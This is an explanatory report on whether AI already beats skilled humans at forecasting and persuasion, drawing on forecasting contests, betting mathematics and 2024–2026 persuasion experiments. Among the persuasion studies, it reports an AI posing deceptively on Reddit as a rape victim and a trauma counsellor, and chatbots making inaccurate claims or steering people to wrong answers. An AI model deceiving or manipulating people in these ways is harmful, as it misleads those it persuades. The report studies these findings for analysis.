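Most of the questions in these contests are about whether something will happen within weeks or months. Decision-makers often have other questions, such as what would happen if they acted differently. Prediction markets offer few conditional questions, which are about the probability of one event given another, partly because the markets have to refund everybody if the condition isn't met.

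The poor results of AI systems in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 test are still the main evidence. Researchers there told Astral Codex Ten that they expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at this kind of forecasting. They wouldn't guess whether it was better than an average intelligent person. A new benchmark was due within a few months. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461*, Cassi replied that it was confident in its conditional forecasts and already sold them to institutions. Those sales show demand for the forecasts but don't show that they are accurate.

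Even a perfect conditional forecast may not answer a causal question. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the economy is weak before an election. If it is weak, the Democrats have a 70% chance of winning and there is a 50% chance of a recession the next year. If it is strong, those chances are 40% and 10%. Even if the winner has no effect on the economy, the chance of a recession is 35% if the Democrats win and 23% if they lose, because a Democratic win is more likely when the economy is already weak.

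One remedy is to ask for a separate forecast for every combination of relevant facts and compare cases that differ only in who wins. Ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel but manageable for an AI system. The method still requires someone to think of all the important facts. Alexander reports that at least one company tries this and that nobody has studied how well it works. The Institute's Freeciv experiments should provide some evidence.

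It takes years to find out who was right about long-range forecasts. ForecastBench includes questions up to ten years ahead, but most of those that have resolved are short-range. Forecasts in the Cup extend about four months ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this. Alexander knows of one encouraging study of forecasts 25 years ahead, but it covers only humans.

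A slightly longer test will start in early 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* says AI agents can enter and win prizes, and Metaculus will post its own AI forecasts on every question. About 35 questions should resolve by the end of 2027, which is too few to separate forecasters of similar skill.

### How the forecasting prediction stands

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform" trained humans, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. By December 2026 no live contest had shown that it does. The best AI systems have matched a superforecaster panel from 2024 and a live team of professionals, and AI's wins in the Summer Cup were over individuals. The prediction allows for AI matching trained humans, so it stands for now.

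Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that human forecasters are near the limit is harder to defend now than when they published it in April 2025. The bots then trailed the Pros by about 18 points, and critics could not have pointed to a contest in which AI was even close. A year later the bots had caught up, so anyone defending the claim now has to explain why AI systems would stop at this level. The claim would be strongest if scores flattened out over the next few seasons while the underlying models kept improving.

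In Ren and Khoja's version of the question, the answer would be "yes" if, by the end of November 2026, AI systems either beat superforecasters or scored better than platforms like Polymarket on a representative set of questions. AI systems had not beaten superforecasters on ForecastBench, where the Institute itself spoke of parity. Cassi's system may have scored better than such platforms, but the margin could partly be luck, and Good Judgment would not call the set of questions representative.

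The largest gap in the evidence concerns geopolitical questions. The headline scores mix wars and elections with petrol prices, company filings and temperature records, so an AI system could be ahead overall but behind on the geopolitical questions that the prediction covers, or the reverse. If scores varied from question to question as much as they did in spring, a test on geopolitical questions alone would need nearly 300 of them to have an 80% chance of a significant result for a bot team with a true lead of 3 points, equivalent to saying 72% where the Pros say 70%. The Pros answered 99 questions in spring, across all subjects.

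## What a small forecasting edge is worth

Suppose Narayanan and Kapoor are right that even the best possible forecaster would beat today's best teams by only a few percentage points on a typical question. That lead could still be worth a lot to someone who can use it many times, so a limit on accuracy doesn't necessarily limit the advantage it brings. Casinos keep, on average, only 2.7% of the money bet on single-zero roulette, but they make a lot from the game because people place so many bets.

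### How an edge compounds

A trader's edge is the difference between her probability and the market price, when her probability is more accurate. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a bill passes costs 60 cents, and the bill has a 65% chance of passing. Every 60 cents she spends brings back 65 cents on average, a gain of 8.3%. But if she spends all her money on the contract, she has a 35% chance of losing it all. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out what share of her money a gambler should stake to make it grow fastest in the long run.

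Let m be the price, p the true probability and f the share of her money that she stakes. If the bill passes, each dollar she has becomes 1 − f + f/m. If it fails, each dollar becomes 1 − f. Gains and losses multiply over many bets, so her long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of these two factors:

g = p ln(1 − f + f/m) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

This is highest when

f = (p − m) / (1 − m).

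With that stake, her money is multiplied by p/m if she wins and by (1 − p)/(1 − m) if she loses, so

g = p ln(p/m) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − m)).

The term ln(p/m) is her log score minus the market's when the event happens, and the other logarithm is the same difference when it doesn't. Her growth rate therefore equals her expected lead over the market in log score.

For the bill, she should stake 12.5% of her money. A win increases her money by 8.3% and a loss reduces it by 12.5%, so her average logarithmic growth is about 0.0053 per bet. After 1,000 independent bets she would typically have about 200 times her starting money, if she could always stake as much as she wanted. She would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of ending with less than she started with.

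Her Brier score is only 0.0025 better than the market's, and a contest would need roughly 1,500 similar questions for that lead to reach two standard errors. On Metaculus's head-to-head scale, her lead is 0.53 points per question, about twice the Pros' statistically insignificant lead over the bots in summer 2026. An edge might therefore be very profitable even if no current contest could detect it.

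Alexander's lowest estimate of the ceiling roughly corresponds to an AI system that forecasts 64% or 36% when the market price is 50%. If it could bet any amount, that system would double its money about every 17 bets. Traders would notice it, though Reeves might call it only "slightly superhuman".

### What limits the gains

The formula assumes that the trader knows the true probability and trades for free. The table shows what happens to the bet at 60 cents when these assumptions fail.

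| Situation | Share staked | Growth per bet | Typical result after 1,000 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| She says 65%, and the truth is 65% | 12.5% | 0.0053 | 200 times her money |
| The same, with a 2-cent fee per contract | 7.9% | 0.0019 | 7 times |
| She says 62%, and the truth is 62% | 5% | 0.0008 | 2.3 times |
| She says 65%, but the truth is 62% | 12.5% | −0.0011 | a third of her money |

Growth is roughly proportional to the square of the edge, so small costs and errors eliminate most of it. In the last row, the forecaster is right that the contract is underpriced but still loses money, because the market's 60% is closer to the truth than her 65%. Dominus found that most ForecastBench entries are usually worse than the market, and a forecaster like that will do badly however she sizes her bets.

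Thin markets are a more basic problem, since a trader can only buy what somebody will sell. FutureSearch's *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* (2026) describes a simulation on Kalshi's real order books, which list the offers to buy and sell at each price. On 26 February the company compared its AI forecasts for 153 questions with the market prices and found 24 worth betting on. The simulation tried to split $100,000 equally among them but could spend only about $50,000 at acceptable prices, and only eight bets reached their full size of $4,167. It could bet only $60 on the question with the biggest disagreement, which was whether SpaceX would launch more than 12 rockets that month. The AI put the chance at 45% and the market at 6%, but with two days of February left, the AI may well have been wrong.

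Limits on stakes keep winnings from compounding. If the trader in the example could never bet more than $4,000 on a question, she would still earn a good income, about $330,000 on average over 1,000 bets, however rich she already was.

Much of the money in these markets may also be out of reach. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reported that sports made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's. FutureSearch avoids sports because it expects dedicated bettors with statistical models to do better there. It also avoids questions that insiders can answer, such as who won a reality show that has already been filmed.

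Correlated bets are riskier than they look. In the February portfolio, nearly a third of the money was in four bets about the Texas Senate race, and all of them would do better if Jasmine Crockett beat James Talarico for the Democratic nomination. FutureSearch kept each bet small by dividing the money equally. But someone who treated eight bets on one primary as independent, and put 12.5% of her money on each, would have a 35% chance of losing everything.

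Finally, rivals with the same tools will compete for the same profit. Competition probably can't remove all of it, because some has to remain to pay for the research. The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that prices can't reflect all available information if that information is costly to gather. If prices did, nobody would earn anything by gathering it, so people would stop, and prices would no longer reflect it.

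AI reduces the profit that has to remain in a market to make forecasting worthwhile. At an expected gain of 8.3%, a trader who pays $10,000 for a forecast has to stake about $120,000 to break even, and the markets FutureSearch found are too thin for that. FutureSearch spent about 60 cents per question, which a stake of about $7 would cover. Cheap AI forecasts should therefore make prices more accurate on thousands of small questions that no human professional would have been paid to study, and leave less profit for later traders.

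### What AI traders have earned

Theo Summer used AI tools to turn $35 into about $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months. Hindustan Times calls it the sixth-best return in the site's history. Summer did this before he co-founded Preseen, according to Agarwal's *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions* (2026). Agarwal led the first major investment in Preseen, so he has a reason to publicize the story.

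Summer's money grew about 55,000-fold, which is nearly 16 doublings, or about one every two weeks. Skill probably explains much of this, since few people gamble so boldly for seven months and Summer's bot also won a Metaculus tournament. But luck could produce such a result if enough people tried. At fair prices, the chance of multiplying your money 55,000-fold is at most 1 in 55,000, so if a million people each gambled $35 this way, we would expect at most about 18 to succeed.

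Astral Codex Ten reports that Alexander asked him whether he could do it again, which would have left him with more than $100 billion. He said no, because Kalshi has only so much easy money and his AI had already taken it. Other people with similar systems were starting to compete with him. Thin markets can let someone double a few dollars every two weeks, but they don't have enough money in them to double a few million that quickly.

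Even a real profit doesn't prove the trader's probabilities were better. Dan Schwarz, FutureSearch's chief executive, says in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here* that most AI systems making money on Polymarket aren't trying to predict better. Some earn the difference between buying and selling prices, some look for prices that contradict each other, and some trade on news before others do.

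FutureSearch tries to profit from forecasting. Its $100,000 portfolio on Kalshi gained 6% from June to September 2026, according to Hindustan Times, or about 26% a year if that continued. Schwarz cautions that the company's profits fluctuate wildly because it has made only a few hundred trades. The result is consistent with a real edge, but three months is too short to show one.

In August 2025 FutureSearch's AI system forecast the profits of every company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. FutureSearch then built a simulated portfolio that bet on the companies that looked most undervalued and against those that looked most overvalued. According to its *Can AI Forecast Stocks Through Fundamental Analysis?*, by May 2026 the portfolio was earning 21% a year beyond what the market's movements would explain, with a Sharpe ratio (returns divided by how much they vary) of 3.1.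 Over about nine months, that is roughly 2.7 standard errors above zero. A single portfolio chosen in advance would seldom do that well by luck, but companies are more likely to publicize portfolios that did well, and real trades would have cost money.

Interest rates are a harder test because market prices already forecast them very well. In the Financial Times test that Good Judgment cites, the AI only matched the market on the US Federal Reserve's decisions since November 2024. The newspaper concluded that the AI "does not yet possess the judgment to see where the market errs". Under Kelly's formula, a trader who agrees with the price should bet nothing and so earns nothing, which means this AI would have given a hedge fund no edge.

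Good Judgment's *Alternative data*, which advertises the company's human forecasts, cites the Financial Times's finding that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than futures markets on the Fed's decisions in 2024 and 2025. The sample is small, since the Fed normally makes eight such decisions a year. Futures may also be easier to beat than prediction markets. National Law Review's *Federal Reserve Researchers Find Prediction Markets Deliver Forecasting Value* describes a study by Federal Reserve staff in which prediction markets picked the right outcome on the eve of every meeting since 2022, a significantly better record than that of futures.

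Before the Fed's September 2025 rate cut, the market price was roughly 92 cents. At that price, a trader who shared the superforecasters' certainty and followed Kelly's formula would have risked all her money for a gain of about 9%.

Public results may be a poor guide to what the best traders earn. Schwarz thinks that if a hedge fund had found a way to profit from superforecasting, outsiders would probably never hear about it. Failed attempts are just as likely to stay private.

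### When a better probability changes a decision

Governments and companies mostly use forecasts to choose what to do, and a more accurate forecast helps only if it leads to a different choice. Suppose a government can reinforce a border for $1 billion, which would prevent an attack that would otherwise cost it $10 billion. It should reinforce if the chance of an attack is above 10%. If its analysts say 8% when the true chance is 12%, it will leave the border alone, and its expected loss will be $1.2 billion instead of the $1 billion it would have spent on reinforcing. If they say 40% when the true chance is 50%, it will reinforce anyway, and the error costs nothing. Yet the second error adds about six times as much to the Brier score as the first.

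In choices like this, the average loss from a forecasting error is at most the size of the error multiplied by the stakes. A four-percentage-point error with $10 billion at stake costs at most $400 million on average. Small improvements in accuracy are therefore valuable when the stakes are enormous, as in war, or when an organization makes the same kind of decision many times.

Insurance is an example of the second case. Suppose that half of all ships on a route have a 1% chance of being seized and half have a 3% chance, and that every insurer charges 2% of a ship's value because none can tell them apart. An insurer that learns to tell them apart can offer the safer ships 1.5% and still make a profit, while its rivals keep the riskier ships and lose money on them. The insurer profits from its better forecasts without placing a bet, and its lead could last until its rivals catch up.

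Wars and treaties offer less repetition, and more accurate odds don't create new options. A small country with no reserves and no allies may gain little from learning that the chance of invasion is 40% rather than 25%, although it could still move people and money to safety. A forecast can also fail to reach the person who decides, as the joint chiefs' estimate of a 30% chance of success did before the Bay of Pigs, and a more accurate number would not have reached him either.

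Unlike bets, decisions also tend to need conditional forecasts, where the evidence of AI's skill is weakest. Schwarz imagines an AI company in a dispute with the US government. The company asks an AI how likely an official is to give way within three days if the company writes a letter, supports an export control or weakens its model. Schwarz has no evidence that any company does this.

Schwarz has also found that people struggle to think of questions. In late 2023 he showed FutureSearch's first forecaster to dozens of people, including middle and senior managers. He was shocked that they couldn't say what they wanted to forecast, though their work consisted of decisions that depended on forecasts. They also had to choose a measure of success, such as sales or number of users, before any forecaster could help them.

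Trust may be the most serious constraint. Alexander wrote that he would be excited by AI that could beat a prediction market by 4 to 12 points, because he usually knows roughly how likely something is and consults markets for the detail. But he thinks this gain would probably be tiny compared with what governments would gain from listening to forecasters at all. He doubts AI will make them listen, because many policies already go ahead without any honest expert's support.

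Alexander's own behaviour illustrates the problem. He asked two AI forecasters about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI development, enforced by checks on data centres. FutureSearch said 1% and Preseen said 2.2%. Alexander, whose political allies are putting money and effort into such a treaty, didn't give up on it. He thought the question was too unusual for the forecasters to be reliable, but admitted that he had rejected them the first time they seriously challenged his views. A better reason not to give up is that even a 1% chance may justify a lot of work if success would be valuable enough.

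The first customers face the fewest of these constraints. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* quotes Preseen's other co-founder, Veniamin Veselovsky, as saying that hedge funds buy fastest because they can move quickly when they see a chance of profit. A fund has money ready, can act within minutes and finds out whether the forecast was right. Companies and governments are following more slowly. Mantic, for example, gives a large American company scenarios for how regulation of its industry might develop, and has worked for the British government. These accounts come from the sellers and show that customers are interested, but they don't show whether the forecasts improved customers' decisions.

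### What AI adds without being more accurate

Even if AI never became more accurate than the best people, it would still be much faster and cheaper. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch takes about ten minutes and costs a few dollars. When Alexander used a free trial of FutureSearch to ask whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, he got 7% in five minutes for $8. Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how she read the question. Their agreement doesn't show that any of them is right, but a donor deciding whether to support research on colds would have learned about the same from the AI as from the human.

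A forecaster who can research questions cheaply can make more bets. If the trader with a 65% forecast and a 60-cent price had time to research ten such questions a year, her money would typically grow by about 5%. An AI system with the same accuracy could research 1,000 questions and, if the markets were deep enough, multiply its money 200-fold. FutureSearch estimates that its analysis of the S&P 500 cost at least $10,000 in computing and would have taken expert analysts at least 1,000 hours.

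Forecasting faster than others gives an advantage that disappears within minutes. If news raises the chance of a ceasefire from 60% to 80%, everyone may agree on 80% an hour later, but the first buyer still pays 60 cents for a contract soon worth 80. Schwarz spoke to a hedge fund that tried to judge whether breaking news, such as a drone strike, was really disruptive and then trade on Bitcoin's price swings within 300 seconds, which is too fast for any panel of superforecasters.

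For everyone else, the main benefit may be good forecasts for decisions they would otherwise make by guessing. A shop owner who used forecasts as good as a superforecaster's instead of her own guesses might improve her Brier score by around 0.11, the gap between untrained people and superforecasters in the Good Judgment Project. Alexander estimates that when a prediction market is at 50%, the best possible AI would improve on its Brier score by only 0.02 to 0.06. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, but it suggests that making today's best accuracy widely available could be worth more than exceeding it.

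However, if everyone used the same few forecasters, their mistakes would coincide, because most of these forecasters are built on language models from a handful of companies. A bank that misjudges the risk of a war can usually sell its bad investments to a bank that judged the risk differently. If every bank had relied on the same model, they would all try to sell at once.

A trading bot with a fixed budget and a list of permitted markets is the kind of narrow automatic tool that Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge of. An AI forecaster that advises a manager on hundreds of decisions a week fits that description less well. The forecast about colds cited 212 sources, more than the manager could check for each decision.

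## Experiments that set AI against human persuaders

The other half of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about persuasion. Testing it requires experiments in which AI systems and skilled people try to persuade similar audiences. The human persuaders in the 2024 and 2025 experiments were mostly ordinary members of the public, so the results provide little evidence about trained people.

### Early contests with ordinary people

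Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, ran 600 short debates with 900 participants on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. They randomly assigned each participant to debate either GPT-4 or another participant. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

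When GPT-4 had those details, participants had 81% higher odds of ending up agreeing more with the other side than when they debated a human who lacked them. If someone debating a human had an even chance of ending above a given level of agreement, someone debating GPT-4 with the details would have about a 64% chance. Without the details, the odds were 22% higher with GPT-4 than with a human, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.30). Human opponents did no better with the details than without them.

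The 81% figure has barely changed since the preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), which reported 81.7% from 820 people, but the explanation for it is now less certain. The 2025 article reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the personal details than without them (p = 0.04). *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) corrected a calculation error, which raised that p-value to 0.07, so the experiment can't show that the personal details made the difference.

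Debaters with nothing at stake may not try very hard, so Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people to persuade in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. In their main experiment, which had 1,242 participants, some people took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question and earned money for correct answers. Others chatted with them during the quiz and earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for, which was correct on some questions and wrong on others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, was the persuader for another group of quiz takers. The table shows how often quiz takers chose the answer the persuader argued for.

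| Persuader argued for | Claude | Paid humans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 points |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 points |
| Overall | 67.5% | 59.9% | 7.6 points |

The percentages include answers that quiz takers would have chosen anyway, but Liu and colleagues assigned quiz takers at random, so the differences between Claude and the humans are still informative. Claude's lead was smaller for correct answers, partly because 85% of quiz takers paired with humans chose them, which left less room for improvement. Believing a false argument cost quiz takers money, so it was closer to acting against their own interest than changing their minds about school uniforms would be. Claude's advantage shrank as the quiz went on, while the humans' persuasiveness did not decline.

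Other experiments gave conflicting results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined earlier comparisons and found that differences in context, such as the subject discussed, explained much of the disagreement. Its seven studies showed no significant overall difference between people and language models, according to Linch's article for the research organization Forethought, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026). At the end of 2025, it was therefore reasonable to think that AI was about as persuasive as an ordinary person.

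### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, worked out what makes some chatbots more persuasive than others, but their study had no human persuaders. Their preprint reports 76,977 participants, all in the UK, and covers 707 political issues and 19 models. (Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, gives more than 42,000 participants, probably because some people took part more than once.) Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

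Many people had worried that AI would persuade by tailoring its arguments to each listener. In these experiments, giving the models personal information added only 0.4 points, which is another reason to doubt that tailoring explains GPT-4's success in the debates. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. How developers refined a model after that initial training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had refined differently were 3.5 points apart.

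Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then had it choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at every turn of a conversation. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An actor with little money could therefore build a fairly persuasive chatbot.

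They also told the models to use different persuasive strategies. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, while models told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values did worse than those told simply to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

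Hackenburg and colleagues checked the chatbots' claims with software they had validated against professional fact-checkers, and it rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But when they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive choices would move people by 15.9 points, and about 30% of the claims in such conversations were inaccurate. False claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, though, because when the team told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

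If a chatbot persuades mainly by supplying facts, people are at a disadvantage because they can't recall and type facts as quickly as a language model. Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that AI could exceed "even elite human persuaders" for this reason, but they hadn't yet tested any such people.

### The 2026 contest with experts

Kobi Hackenburg and several of the same researchers did so in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint from June 2026 that they revised in November. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. The team preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting data, so they couldn't choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

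In the first three experiments, each participant chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a persuader who argued for one of ten positions on British policy, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. The persuader was either a person or a commercial AI model from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI, and participants weren't told which. The AI models followed the fact-based strategy from the 2025 study. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. Before and after the chat, participants rated their agreement with the position on three questions, which were averaged into a score from 0 to 100.

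The human side came in five kinds:

| Persuaders | Selection and preparation |
|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Ordinary participants from an online research panel |
| Selected laypeople | Winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament |
| Elite debaters | World championship debaters, with about 1.5 hours of live practice |
| Coached elite debaters | Debaters who had also used a coaching tool |
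| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a UK fundraising firm, typically with about 10,000 career conversations |

The experts could research the issues in advance and compete for bonuses of £1,000, which gave them good reason to try. The canvassers also earned £140 an hour and saw the issues a week ahead. The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own records and see what the AI would have said at important moments.

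AI was more persuasive than every human group, and it still beat the debaters after the coaching. In the June version, canvassers moved people 6.9 points further than the control conversation did, and AI moved them 5.9 points further than the canvassers did (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5). AI's total effect was about 12.8 points, nearly twice the canvassers'.

The team checked several of the features of the experiments that could have exaggerated the gap. Human persuaders often held several conversations in a row, but they did not become less persuasive as they went. In the first two experiments, participants were less likely to drop out of conversations with AI, but AI still led when the team assumed the pattern of dropouts least favourable to it. Other researchers can reproduce the statistics from published data but can read only 24 of the conversations, because the UK AI Security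 Institute, which funded the work, doesn't allow the release of the rest. The institute says that the conversations often contain personal data and that someone could use them to train persuasive models.

The chat software may have given AI a more serious advantage. The team disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-generated text out of the human conversations, and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A real campaign worker who argues about pensions all day would have a file of statistics and prepared answers to paste. The experts' week of research was less useful if they had to retype their findings one sentence at a time.

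Debaters and canvassers also normally speak to their audiences, but everyone in these experiments typed. Before the first experiment, each debater had only about five practice conversations and got no feedback on how persuasive they had been. The coaching gave them that feedback, so lack of feedback alone can't explain AI's lead.

### Slowing the AI down

The second experiment tested whether AI won by delivering more information. In one condition, the team slowed the AI models to the debaters' pace and limited the length of the models' messages. The debaters had averaged 51 words per message and 92 seconds per reply, or about 33 words a minute including thinking time.

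The delay was simple to add, but the models didn't reliably obey an instruction to write about 51 words. The team therefore corrected the target every day. If a share p of the planned conversations was complete and a model's messages had averaged M words so far, its new target was

(51 − p × M) / (1 − p).

For example, a model that averaged 61 words over the first 40% of the conversations would get a target of about 44 words for the rest, to bring its overall average back to 51.

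With these limits on the AI, coached debaters tied with it. The limits cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 or 7 points, and they found the AI more human-like.

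The number of claims also predicted how persuasive each group of human or AI persuaders was. When the team compared conversations with similar numbers of claims, AI was about as persuasive as human experts. The remaining difference was about one point in either direction, depending on which conversations the team included, and neither result was significant. AI's advantage seems to come from delivering more information in the same time, not from a new kind of argument.

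Salvi and colleagues' debates fit this explanation fairly well. They told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so its human opponents wrote more than it did. Without personal details about its opponents, GPT-4 had no significant advantage.

The evidence for the explanation is incomplete. Linch points out that the humans tied the AI only when they were coached and the AI was limited. The limits also changed more than the number of facts, since people felt less understood by the slower AI. The strong correlation between claims and persuasion is across group averages, so it doesn't mean that the number of facts explains nearly all of the difference between people who change their minds and people who don't. A direct test would randomly vary the number of facts while keeping speed and message length the same.

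### Raising money

The fourth experiment measured donations to charity. Participants received a £1 bonus and talked by text with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from the firm AppcoUK. They could then give any part of the £1 to Save the Children. The canvassers had experience with this cause, since AppcoUK had raised money for it from 2016 to 2023. The team told Claude to explain what individual donations achieve in practice.

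According to the November version, the amount AI raised above a control conversation was more than three times what the canvassers raised above it, a lead of 14.7 pence per person. In the June version, AI raised 17.2 pence more than the control conversation and the canvassers raised 6.4 pence more, so the ratio was nearly three and the lead was 10.8 pence. AI persuaded more people to give, and its donors also gave more on average.

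The experiment is better evidence that AI beat the canvassers than of how many times more effective it was. The confidence interval for the canvassers' effect in June ran from zero to 12.8 pence. If their true effect was 12 pence, AI was less than one and a half times as effective, and if it was 1 penny, AI was 17 times as effective. Linch accepts that AI won this experiment but thinks the paper overstates the result, because the canvassers were competing for fractions of a pound. The firm's real campaign raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, about £36.50 each. People who give away most of a free pound might react quite differently to a request for £36.

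The information explanation also fits this experiment less well. The team had told Claude to use only information about the charity's impact, but participants rated it above the canvassers on empathy and on all seven persuasive techniques the team asked about, including getting people to plan what they would do and moving from small commitments to larger ones. Claude may have been better at several kinds of persuasion, or people who liked the conversation may have given it high marks for everything. The team didn't run a version with a slower Claude, so nobody knows whether speed explains the donations as well as the changes in opinion. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that conversations full of facts were good at changing attitudes but less effective at getting people to take political action.

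### How the two sides can read the results

The results count against the general claim that trained people are already near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for some minor human limitations, and slow typing could qualify, but a limitation is hard to call minor when removing it nearly doubles the effect. The AI Futures Project can also point out that how fast people recall and type facts doesn't determine how much a listener can be persuaded. Listeners' resistance was supposed to set the limit on persuasion, but in these experiments AI moved listeners further than skilled humans did.

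The commercial models in the 2026 experiments had also had no special training in persuasion. The 2025 experiments suggest that such training would help, although it added less to the best commercial models than to the open ones. Ethical rules may also keep studies from measuring all that AI can do. Linch describes a covert experiment in which researchers in Zurich let GPT-4o post on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The AI posed as a rape victim and as a trauma counsellor, which a laboratory study with consenting participants would be unlikely to allow. Its accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of users for persuasiveness, whereas GPT-4o had ranked at about the 78th percentile in an OpenAI test in which contractors rated written arguments. The Reddit comparison was with ordinary users of the forum, though, not professionals.

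Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that people in the experiments did not have the teams and simple tools that their prediction allows. One person could look up facts while another typed, or a canvasser could paste text from a well-organized file. If AI's only advantage is speed, such a team might catch up without using AI. The 2026 experiments show that trained individuals lose to AI in a typed conversation, but nobody has tested AI against people with the teams and tools that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind.

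They can also argue that the information advantage has a limit. In the 2026 data, persuasion rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each tripling of claims added about the same amount. Going from 12 claims to 37 is roughly one tripling, and another would require about 110 claims in a 14-minute conversation, or eight a minute, while the listener is also typing replies. Few people could take in that much. AI may therefore be closer to the limit of this method than to the limit the AI Futures Project imagines, though a different method could have a higher limit.

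A loose comparison between the two years points the same way. The most persuasive model in the 2025 study, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved people by 11.8 points. The AI models in the June 2026 comparison with canvassers moved them by about 12.8, despite a year of rapid progress in other skills. The issues and methods differed, so this can't establish a plateau. The small gain could also mean that developers were not trying to make their models more persuasive.

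A fact from AI was about as persuasive as a fact from a human, which gives some support to Narayanan's view that there is a limit to how persuasive a piece of text can be. But a persuader who can fit three times as many facts into a conversation is still more persuasive overall, so a limit on each argument doesn't stop AI from being more persuasive than people.

The 2026 experiments barely tested whether people would act against their own interest, which the prediction requires. The participants were also paid to stay in the conversation. Simon, who studies the effects of AI at Oxford and accepts the laboratory results, thinks getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. When the team surveyed participants again in September 2026, much of the effect on attitudes had faded, for both human and AI persuaders.

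Voice conversations would be a good test of the information explanation. People speak at about 150 words a minute, more than four times as fast as the debaters typed, so a human expert could deliver far more facts aloud. AI's lead should shrink considerably in a phone call if it won mainly because people type slowly, but much of the lead should remain if AI won because it has more relevant facts ready than any person can remember. The 2026 team lists speech and face-to-face conversation among its open questions.

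## What would count as superhuman persuasion, and why it is hard to measure

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has twice said that "superpersuasion" has arrived. In *Import AI 414*, an issue of his newsletter, Clark (2025) declared it "here" after Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat ordinary people who were paid for steering quiz takers towards an answer. In *Import AI 462*, Clark (2026) used the word again for AI's wins over debaters and canvassers, calling the results "definitive". A few weeks later, Reeves wrote in AGI Friday that two leading AI models were "infodumping" at him about how AI was already superhuman at persuasion, and that he didn't believe it.

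Reeves gave no reasons for his doubt, but it is compatible with everything Clark reported, because people use "superhuman persuasion" for several different abilities. *My brush with superhuman persuasion*, a LessWrong post, calls the term loosely defined and argues that any strict benchmark would soon become useless, presumably because developers would train their systems to do well on the benchmark instead of to persuade.

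### From ordinary people to almost anyone

The table lists five possible standards, from easiest to hardest. Points are on the 0-to-100 agreement scale from the 2026 experiments.

| What AI would have to do | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Persuade better than an ordinary person | It does in typed conversation, by about 8 points |
| Persuade better than trained experts | It does in typed conversation, by about 4 to 6 points |
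| Persuade better than a trained team with simple tools | Nobody has tested this |
| Persuade better than any human could | Unknown, because nobody knows the human maximum |
| Persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest | None |

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested debaters and canvassers, and acknowledges that salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better. Beating the experts who took part also falls well short of beating every human. The paper estimates a separate effect for each of the 275 people who did the persuading in its first two experiments. None did better than AI, which moved listeners by 13.9 points, while the best of them, a coached debater, moved listeners by 9.9.

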